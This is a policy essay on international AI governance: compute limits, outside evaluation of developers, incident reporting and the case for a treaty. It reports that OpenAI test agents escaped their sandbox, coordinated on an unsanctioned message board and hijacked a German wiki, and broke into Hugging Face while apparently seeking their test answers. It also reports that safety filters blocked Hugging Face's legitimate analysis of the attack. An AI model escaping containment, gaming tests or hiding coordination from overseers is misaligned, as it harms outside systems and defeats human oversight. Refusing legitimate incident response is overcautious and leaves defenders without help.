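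Training a model of a given ability also takes less computing over time. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed to a third each year. A model that needed 29,000 chips for 100 days would need about 9,600 a year later and 3,200 the year after that. A fixed computing limit would therefore allow more capable models every year, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and hardly changes. Governments could let a technical body lower the limit regularly without renegotiating the treaty, but a lower limit would cover more companies and universities, and eventually ordinary computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which assesses whether enforcing rules through hardware is technically feasible, excludes consumer graphics chips.

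Governments could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose this in a draft agreement to prevent the premature development of AI much more capable than humans. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit both the scale of training and dangerous research. Verification is central to the draft because the parties would not trust each other. The limit on scale is easier to check than the limit on research, which can happen in a notebook or a conversation. To police research thoroughly, a state would have to watch its scientists far more closely than its data centres.

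Models that a developer keeps for internal use, for example to write code or speed up its own research, are also hard to track, because the chips running them look like any others from outside the building. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave the non-profit evaluator METR access to internal models and private information so that it could examine the risks from AI agents working inside their companies. The resulting report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, draws on evidence that satellites and chip records cannot supply.

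Counting chips also does not show whether a model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people who talk about verifying AI safety have skipped a step, because companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Scientists also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An inspector can check the claim "We will train nothing above 10²⁶ operations" but cannot yet check "Our model is well aligned". International verification will therefore have to begin with promises about chips, security and procedures, even though the danger comes from what the models do.

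### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best-documented case of an outsider checking a frontier developer with its consent. In a report published in August 2026, Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers did not intend. It gave METR a fuller internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training and safeguards had made them safe. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

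The withheld material changed part of Jurkovic and colleagues' judgement. Examples that appeared only in the internal report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A scientific panel or foreign government with only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication. But they relied entirely on a document Anthropic had written. They could question its reasoning but could not look for problems it left out, so the review was not verification in the strict sense.

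Anthropic soon offered much more, announcing "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The company has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. METR used its new access to study how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

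METR had greater access, but other readers could not see most of the evidence it had found most informative because Anthropic removed it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the missing material. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern in a race. But METR also said that much of the evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation, just as they previously had to trust Anthropic's.

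Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, complains that METR has too few staff and is too close to the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to refuse the audit. Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight, since METR later published less favourable conclusions than Anthropic's own. The objection that METR lacks power over Anthropic is harder to answer, because Anthropic can end its access whenever it likes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

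### When consent is enough

Voluntary monitoring is enough when the party being monitored benefits from it. A developer may want to reassure customers, insurers or a worried government, who will trust an outside evaluator more than the developer itself. Countries that host monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban benefit from the shared data. Without a treaty, governments could set up an international body to collect voluntary evidence about AI chips, large data centres and tests, and it would learn a good deal. Governments could also draw conclusions from a refusal if everyone could see who had been asked.

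The companies most worth checking have the strongest reasons to refuse evaluators access. A developer with an excellent safety record will usually allow it, but one that has just discovered an alarming ability in its newest model may want to wait until after the launch. Voluntary access also tends to disappear when it is most needed, since a company can withdraw in a crisis. If governments rely on an evaluator's findings to decide whether a model is too dangerous, the evaluator needs a legal right to enter, see original records and tell the authorities what it finds. A national parliament can grant that right over the companies in its territory without a treaty, as it does with banks.

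A treaty becomes necessary when one government wants to check on another. American law can open a laboratory in California to American inspectors, but it gives Chinese officials no right to see the results. Goodwill and satellites may be enough for a while if the two governments have only promised to share information about large training runs. But if they have accepted limits that would be profitable to break, each will want a right of access that the other cannot cancel when it has something to hide.

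The Non-Proliferation Treaty also rests on consent, but states gave it in advance, when they chose to join. A state can still withdraw with three months' notice. That is useful warning when a bomb programme takes years, but the training run of 10²⁶ operations takes only 100 days. Under an AI treaty with the same clause, a government could announce its withdrawal, start training that day and have a finished model within days of the withdrawal taking effect. The notice period would have to be longer than the run, and inspectors would need to keep their access until the notice period ended.

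## Reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses

Inspectors look for broken commitments, but AI can cause a crisis in several countries even when everyone has kept their commitments. Routine incident reports help monitors spot patterns and can wait a month. But if an AI agent has broken into one bank and is already trying others, those other banks need an early warning that night, even if half the facts are missing. Shutting the agent down on servers in several countries requires joint emergency action, and officials need legal powers as well as information to take it.

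Nuclear safety and health have treaties that oblige a government to tell others bad news. Computer security relies mostly on goodwill.

### The convention that followed Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government warned no one abroad. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,000 km away, and Swedish officials worked out from the wind that the source was in the Soviet Union. The Soviet government admitted the accident that evening. By then, neighbouring countries had lost more than two days in which they could have tested milk, kept cattle indoors and handed out iodine tablets.

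Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months after the explosion. It took effect a month later because it needed the consent of only three states, and some gave theirs by signing alone. The Soviet Union joined before the end of the year, and more than 120 states are now parties.

A government must report an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another state. It must notify the states at risk and the IAEA "forthwith" of the accident's nature, time and location, and keep sending the information other countries need to protect people, such as radiation measurements and weather data. Each party names a contact point, and both these and the IAEA's own must be reachable at any hour. The duty does not cover accidents with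 nuclear weapons, although the five main nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

Few accidents have tested the convention. After the Fukushima disaster began in March 2011, Japan reported to the IAEA, but its head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo within a week to ask for faster and more detailed information. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large reprocessing plant, but Russia denied any accident there and no government has accepted responsibility. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, so the government concerned could argue it had no duty to notify anyone.

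The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets no penalty for failing to report, and each government decides whether an accident meets the threshold. Radiation detectors in neighbouring countries will usually reveal a large accident that a government tries to hide, as they did after Chernobyl in 1986. No such detectors exist for an AI model that escapes its developer's control, so an AI convention would depend much more on governments reporting honestly.

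### Health emergencies and the reasons to delay

The International Health Regulations bind 196 states. Governments revised them in 2005, after China had been slow to report the SARS epidemic, and they now require states to report a broader range of events than the nuclear convention does. Officials assess whether an event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it might spread abroad and whether it might lead to limits on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. The 24 hours begin only after officials have assessed the event, and they may take up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so a government can take three days to notify the WHO without breaching the regulations.

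The WHO can also ask the government to confirm news reports or tips from doctors, which makes it harder for the government to stay silent about an outbreak. Its head, the Director-General, may then declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts and the affected government. That government cannot veto the declaration, but other states are free to ignore the recommendations that come with it.

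Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014. The WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, declared an emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. Internal emails later showed that senior officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would antagonise the affected countries and damage their economies. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, though nobody knows how many of them an earlier declaration would have saved.

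With COVID-19, some of the delay came earlier. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The next day they asked the government to confirm it, and they received an answer on 3 January, although the Regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January and could not agree. Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency on 30 January, by which time doctors had confirmed nearly 8,000 cases, 82 of them outside China.

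Reporting early often hurts the country that does it. In November 2021, South African scientists quickly identified the Omicron variant and their government told the WHO. Within days, dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Bans like these give health ministers a reason to hesitate before reporting the next unusual laboratory result. AI developers and their governments have similar reasons to hesitate, since an early report may bring lawsuits, a lower share price or demands to withdraw a profitable model.

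Amendments to the Regulations that took effect in September 2025 add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. They also set up a committee on implementation and a mechanism to help poorer countries find funding. The funding mechanism may improve early reporting, because countries need laboratories to detect outbreaks before they can report them. But the amendments do little to protect countries from travel bans when they report an outbreak. The United States rejected the amendments.

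The procedure for amending the Regulations may be more useful for AI than the amendments themselves. An amendment binds every party that does not reject it within a set period, so it can take effect without waiting for each party to ratify it. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to keep its list of reportable incidents up to date.

### Response teams that cooperate without a treaty

In November 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The American government responded by funding an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University, and other countries and companies soon set up their own. In 1990 several of these teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 700 member teams in over 100 countries.

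Most of the work is informal. If a team in Brazil traces an attack to a server in Poland, it contacts the Polish team, which asks the hosting company to take the server offline. The teams mark sensitive messages with a colour. Recipients may not share a red message, for example, but may pass a green one on within their professional community. The colours are not legally binding, but other teams will soon stop sending warnings to a team that ignores them.

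Incident response teams can ask each other for help directly, which is faster than diplomacy and works because almost every team will soon need a favour from another. But a team can't compel another to help. It also needs a counterpart abroad, and low-income countries have very few response teams. Politics can also interfere. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. An AI emergency could easily involve countries that are not talking to each other, and a network that relies on goodwill would be least useful then.

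### Who told whom about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone, and they were apparently looking for the answers to their test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately used an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

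Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July it told the public and the police (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026), but it did not know who was behind the attack. OpenAI contacted the company that same day, also without knowing who was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses an OpenAI presentation to reconstruct what happened next. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff found signs of an attack inside their own systems. The next day they asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and keys, and learned that it had already done so. They realised only then that the two incidents were the same.

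OpenAI (2026) published its account on 21 July. It also informed the maker of a program whose flaw the agents had exploited, and promised to notify the owners of other online services where the agents had used exposed credentials. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

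The developer may not have had to report the break-in to any AI regulator. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer would have to investigate for weeks to find out whether an incident met these conditions, but the purpose of a report is to start such an investigation.

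European law has a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, while OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal prototype. Developers usually have their most capable models in-house before release, so a rule that applies only from release will miss some of the most informative accidents.

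### Why the trigger matters more than the clock

The deadlines in force, or about to be, differ by a factor of fifteen or more.

| Rule | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear notification convention | "Forthwith" | States at risk and the IAEA |
| International Health Regulations | 24 hours after the government's assessment | WHO |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | State of New York |
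| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for incidents affecting critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State emergency office; law enforcement for the 24-hour report |

The two-day limit appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and the 24-hour rule for imminent threats appears in a California State Assembly bill analysis (2025).

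If all these reporting deadlines had applied to the Hugging Face break-in, counting from 20 July, when OpenAI understood what had happened, California's would have fallen on 4 August, New York's on 23 July and a 24-hour deadline on 21 July. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly on 21 July anyway. Even the strictest deadline would not have helped, because Hugging Face had already spent more than a week not knowing who had attacked it.

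An earlier reporting trigger might have helped. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity by its agents in May, according to Mission Local. If it had been required to report such activity, an official with a list of recent escapes could have called OpenAI as soon as Hugging Face described its intruder. An earlier trigger would also produce many reports of trivial events. Developers could keep these short and send them in batches, and Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for all but the most severe cases. EU cybersecurity law already staggers reporting sensibly, requiring important firms to send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within about a month.

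The two treaties require governments to inform each other or an international organisation, while the AI laws require companies to inform their regulator, which may not pass the information on. CalMatters (2025) reports that in California, the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and companies may black out trade secrets even in the copies that legislators see. The state will publish only a summary, starting in 2027. Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States and its allies should exchange selected reports, and note that the AI Act lets the EU do so with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement.

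In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. Seetharaman and Satter reported on 4 September, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that OpenAI officials learned of it weeks before the public did. The company has since filed a report with the European Commission, which would not give the date. Outside researchers had found the agents' messages. No American official had a duty to tell German officials whether similar agents were on other German sites.

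### A common definition and a severity scale

After that summer, many people wanted governments to agree on what an AI incident is. At the UN Security Council in September, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition and Sam Altman asked for faster ways to report and classify incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The Paris Declaration's signers later recognised the value of aligning their classifications.

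Agreement alone will not produce a good definition. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, so if one of these laws doesn't cover the break-in, none of them does. A better definition would include unauthorised access to outside systems and the failure of a barrier meant to contain a model, whether or not anyone was harmed.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already collects AI incidents from news reports and has drawn up a common reporting framework, which the European Commission wants its own forms to match. But the OECD's public database relies on AI to summarise the news, and two of its entries give different, incorrect dates for the same takeover of a German wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German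 Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. Anyone counting entries would also count this case twice. News reports are a reasonable way to find incidents, but a person should check each case with the developer or the victim before it enters the statistics.

Companies' voluntary disclosures have a different kind of gap. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, with six reports from the previous six months. Two months later, California's attorney general sued the company over the break-in. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public. No court has tested this claim yet, and some of the 80 may have been minor. Outsiders could judge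 how serious they were if all developers logged such incidents by the same rules. According to The Decoder, METR has proposed such a system, with independent researchers investigating the most serious cases or at least reviewing the findings. METR's own inquiry at OpenAI was narrower because the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

A severity scale for AI incidents could borrow from the nuclear industry's International Nuclear Event Scale. Since 1990 that scale has rated events from 1 to 7 according to their effects on people, the state of the barriers at the plant and how many layers of safety remained. An event that hurt nobody can still reach level 3 if almost no safety layers remained to prevent an accident. A similar scale for AI would give the Hugging Face break-in roughly the right rating, low for harm and high for failed safeguards.

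A severity scale like the one used for nuclear accidents is too slow to serve as an alarm. Japanese officials raised Fukushima to level 7 a month after the earthquake, when they had better estimates of the radiation released. Officials handling emergency reports need a much cruder test, such as whether the event is still going on and whether its effects could reach another country.

### The weaknesses in internet cryptography

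In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had made the discoveries in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. They had "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell how long the government knew before it warned others.

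The United States told Britain about the discovery through classified channels. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who had found the weaknesses to the US National Security Agency (NSA). It is not publicly known which other governments received a briefing. Those without one had to rely on a public warning the NSA issued on 2 December.

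That warning was confusing. Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack, which independent experts considered impractical, on the newer standards meant to replace today's cryptography. The NSA then urged operators of the most sensitive networks to switch to those standards immediately, while a separate American statement the same day described the threat as neither immediate nor widespread. Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) write in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

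A treaty modelled on the nuclear convention would probably have entitled other states to nothing, because there had been no accident. They would have had a better case under a trigger like the one in the health regulations, because the discovery was serious and unexpected, and its effects could reach every country with an internet connection. They could then have expected a confidential notice within a day or so of the American government's assessment, and a named official to answer questions.

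They could not reasonably have expected the details. A notice to 190 governments would also reach their intelligence services, some of which would rather exploit the weakness than fix it. American agencies may feel the same temptation, which is one reason other states might want a duty to report. The United States would surely insist on an exception for national security, and other nuclear and cyber powers would want one too.

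Even so, a short notice would have been useful. According to the companies, the newer standards do not share the weaknesses, so a central bank in Ghana or Peru could begin replacing its systems without knowing how the attack works. It would need to know only that the threat was real, which types of system to replace first and how soon. A treaty could require a government to give other governments at least this much by the time it warns its own public, while allowing it to withhold the method. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by mid-2027. Other governments have to choose between such dates with very little information.

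### A duty, a duty officer or a list of contacts

Much of this work needs only a list of people to call. Since 2024 the UN has kept a directory of contact points for cyber incidents, and more than 100 states have nominated officials to it. Governments could add AI specialists, along with someone on call at each frontier developer and large cloud company. The list could also name emergency responders whom developers have vetted in advance. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the analysis, and Hugging Face had to use an openly released Chinese model instead. OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access afterwards.

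An emergency channel helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. The channel for AI incidents that the US government announced in September 2026 could fail in the same way.

Early warning also needs a desk staffed around the clock to receive reports, compare them and decide whom to alert. In July the police had Hugging Face's report and OpenAI had its own logs, but no one had both. A desk could also have sent governments one consistent message about the cryptography. The desk might need a few dozen people. They could work inside an existing organisation or take turns in national offices, as long as rival countries trusted them with confidential reports.

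A binding duty to report is worth the trouble where someone has a strong reason to stay silent. National law can impose this duty on developers, and should cover internal models and near misses. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission's template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to wait. Only a treaty can create such a duty between governments. The treaty could be very short, like the nuclear convention, and require reports of serious threats as well as accidents. It would not stop a government determined to hide an incident, but officials who wanted to warn neighbouring countries could cite it when colleagues told them to wait.

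Joint action depends mostly on national legal powers. Under the 1986 convention on assistance after nuclear accidents, a country can ask for help and others decide what they can offer. The IAEA passes on requests but cannot order anyone to send a team. Similarly, an international desk could tell Singapore that a dangerous AI agent was running in one of its data centres, but only an authority with power under Singapore's law could have it switched off. Governments can check in advance whether such an authority exists and whether it can act outside working hours. The IAEA runs regular exercises with its members to test this for nuclear accidents, and governments could start doing the same for AI without a new agreement.

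## Arguments for and against a binding treaty

Of the functions considered so far, only letting rival governments check on each other and obliging each to warn the others of danger seem to need a treaty. Some governments want binding rules on much more. On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised the idea of a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" at the UN General Assembly. He offered it as one option to explore, though the title of Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) suggests a firmer proposal. In the same week, more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that calls for binding international oversight of frontier models. Ten days earlier, Koh and Walton had argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) that the warnings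 from technology company leaders require urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI.

The argument for a treaty runs as follows:

1. Some of the work requires governments or companies to do things they would rather refuse.
2. Voluntary promises will not get them to do those things.
3. Treaties change how governments behave.
4. Governments can conclude a treaty in time and keep it up to date.

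The conclusion depends on all four premises. A treaty is unnecessary if governments and companies would do the work without one, and it wastes effort if it changes nothing or comes too late. The case for a treaty also depends heavily on what it would require, and the proposals differ greatly on this.

### What the proposals would bind states to do

Balakrishnan called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He did not say which of these should become legal duties. He considered it too late to halt development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

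A framework convention would leave most of the hard decisions to later protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) contrasts it with a series of single-issue treaties. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) suggests such a convention, with protocols on the most urgent issues, including global security. A state that joined would at first bind itself to little more than shared objectives and further negotiation, and the process might stop there. Villalobos and Maas therefore advise negotiators to list the protocols at the outset, with a timetable, according to a review of the proposals, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025).

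Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty to impose firm duties from the start. Under their "conditional" treaty, developers could train models with more than a set amount of computing power only while public evaluators judged the risk acceptable. If a laboratory in Paris began such a run, a public institute, probably the French one, would examine the model at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings as well as its answers. If the institute judged the risk unacceptable, France would have to make the laboratory pause. Private auditors would check the laboratory's security and safety procedures, and cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers used. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

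The difficulty is deciding what is unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's own view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The French and American institutes could test similar models and reach opposite decisions without either country breaking the treaty. A government that wanted its laboratory to beat its competitors could also press its institute to be lenient, and other governments would struggle to prove this.

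Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoid this judgement by setting numerical limits on computing. Their draft agreement bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations require approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who must be present at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. States must also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

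These numbers are only partly consistent. If an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would need nearly five years to reach 10²⁴, so a small unmonitored cluster could hardly break the ban. But in 18 days it could pass 10²², the level above which a run legally needs approval. A site with 29,000 such chips could break the ban in about a day, so inspectors would have to be there already, because they would not have time to travel after a warning.

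Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, and that governments are not yet willing to sign it. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely similar draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, admits that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". Both drafts are more useful as lists of what a ban would have to cover than as texts for diplomats. Even people who favour limits on computing power disagree about where to set them. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compared, regulation starts anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, because nobody knows how much computing power makes a model dangerous.

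A post on the Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposes a different kind of treaty, which would found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The proposal builds on a Chinese initiative of July 2025. Members would accept the organisation's future decisions instead of a fixed limit.

### The treaty that already exists

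Governments have already agreed to one binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty (CAIDP, *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence*, 2024).

States that ratify the treaty must make sure that public authorities use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If an immigration office relies on AI to refuse visas, for example, the government must make sure the office keeps records and gives applicants enough information to contest a decision. States must also have procedures to identify and reduce risks. They must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but they do not have to impose one.

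Each state may either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the principles to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the European Union will rely mainly on its AI Act.

The convention's exemptions cover much of what matters for frontier risk. National defence is outside its scope. A state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still respect international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore apply to an agent that broke into another company's systems during a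 test, but a very large training run would probably remain exempt.

A conference of the parties will oversee the convention. Each state must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can discuss how states apply the convention, recommend how to interpret the text and consider amendments. It has no inspectors and cannot penalise anyone.

The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council. By 23 October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026), and the EU is not a member of the Council. When a member of the House of Lords asked in June when Britain would ratify, the minister gave no date and said that the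 convention "does not create new human rights obligations" and leaves states broad discretion (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Even if every signatory ratified it, the convention would not supply any of the four functions. Its parties would not have to assess the state of AI for the world, adopt a common test for frontier models, check each other's laboratories or respond to an emergency call. The convention encourages them to exchange information, but this falls far short of a system for monitoring risk. It may serve its own worthwhile purpose of protecting people's rights well, but for managing global risks, the specific obligations in a treaty matter much more than whether it is binding.

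### What governments would rather refuse

Opponents of a treaty can fairly reply that most of the work, such as writing reports and comparing test results, can be done without compulsion. International law is therefore mostly unnecessary for these tasks. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026), a law journal article, examines whether international law should govern AI at all.

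A treaty is needed for a few acts that governments have reasons to avoid. A government may not want foreign inspectors in its data centres, just as some have kept nuclear inspectors out of their laboratories. It may prefer not to disclose a software weakness that its own spies could use. If it leads in AI, it will not want to hold back its best developers. Managing some of the most serious risks depends on these few acts, so the objection is a good reason to keep a treaty narrow, but not to do without one.

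### When a promise is not enough

Whether an unenforced promise holds depends on what each government expects to gain by breaking it. Suppose two governments score the possible outcomes. Each gets 3 points if both limit training and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each government then gains one point by racing, whatever the other does, so a promise without a penalty will fail. But if a government loses 3 points when it is caught cheating, the expected penalty exceeds the one-point gain once the chance of discovery is above one third, and cheating no longer benefits it.

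If both governments believe that a rushed model could escape control and harm the country that built it, racing alone might be worth 2 points instead of 4. Each government would then rather limit training as long as the other does too, and it would need reliable information about its rival more than it would need a penalty. Scher and colleagues count on this change of belief, arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make leaders act. If enough leaders came to share this view, a non-binding agreement with good inspections might hold.

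Governments that come to see AI as dangerous may later change their minds, however. A new president may decide that the danger was exaggerated, or a laboratory may report that it has solved the problem of controlling AI. A government that had only invited inspectors could then send them home. A binding right of entry could not physically prevent this, but it would make expelling the inspectors a breach of international law, and the other side could respond by suspending its own duties.

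Binding promises can also weaken over time. *Treaty-Following AI* lists problems that could arise even after governments had negotiated in good faith, including intrusive monitoring and the difficulty of enforcing early promises to share the benefits of AI. A country that gave up its own frontier programme in return for access to someone else's models would have little to bargain with if that access later stopped.

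### Whether treaties change behaviour

Treaties may do less than their supporters hope. In 2022 a team led by Steven Hoffman, a specialist in global health law, published a review of the evidence in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Hoffman describes the review in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years the team screened 24,096 records from 11 databases, found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties, and combined the results of the 82 better ones.

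These studies had measured different things, from child labour to migration, so the team made the results comparable by converting each into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). If a treaty seems to have reduced child labour by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2, it scores 2. A reduction of only 1 point with a standard error of 0.25 scores 4. A high score means that researchers could clearly tell the effect from chance, but not that the effect was large.

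Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. They also found that child labour fell in countries that joined the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty, but rose in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they ignore them.

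The team also found that, outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no detectable difference. The team planned the comparisons by subject and by enforcement before seeing the results, and announced them in its published research plan, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

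For AI, this counts against any treaty that consists of principles, national reports and a regular conference. The Council of Europe's convention has this design, and a UN framework convention could easily end up with it. Poirier and Hoffman go further, arguing that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. They also found signs that treaties had less effect when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because each country weakened the text a little before agreeing to it. That favours negotiating in a small group rather than in the UN General Assembly. But the small forums in their evidence included trade bodies such as the World Trade Organization, so the treaties' subject may explain the difference as much as the number of countries does.

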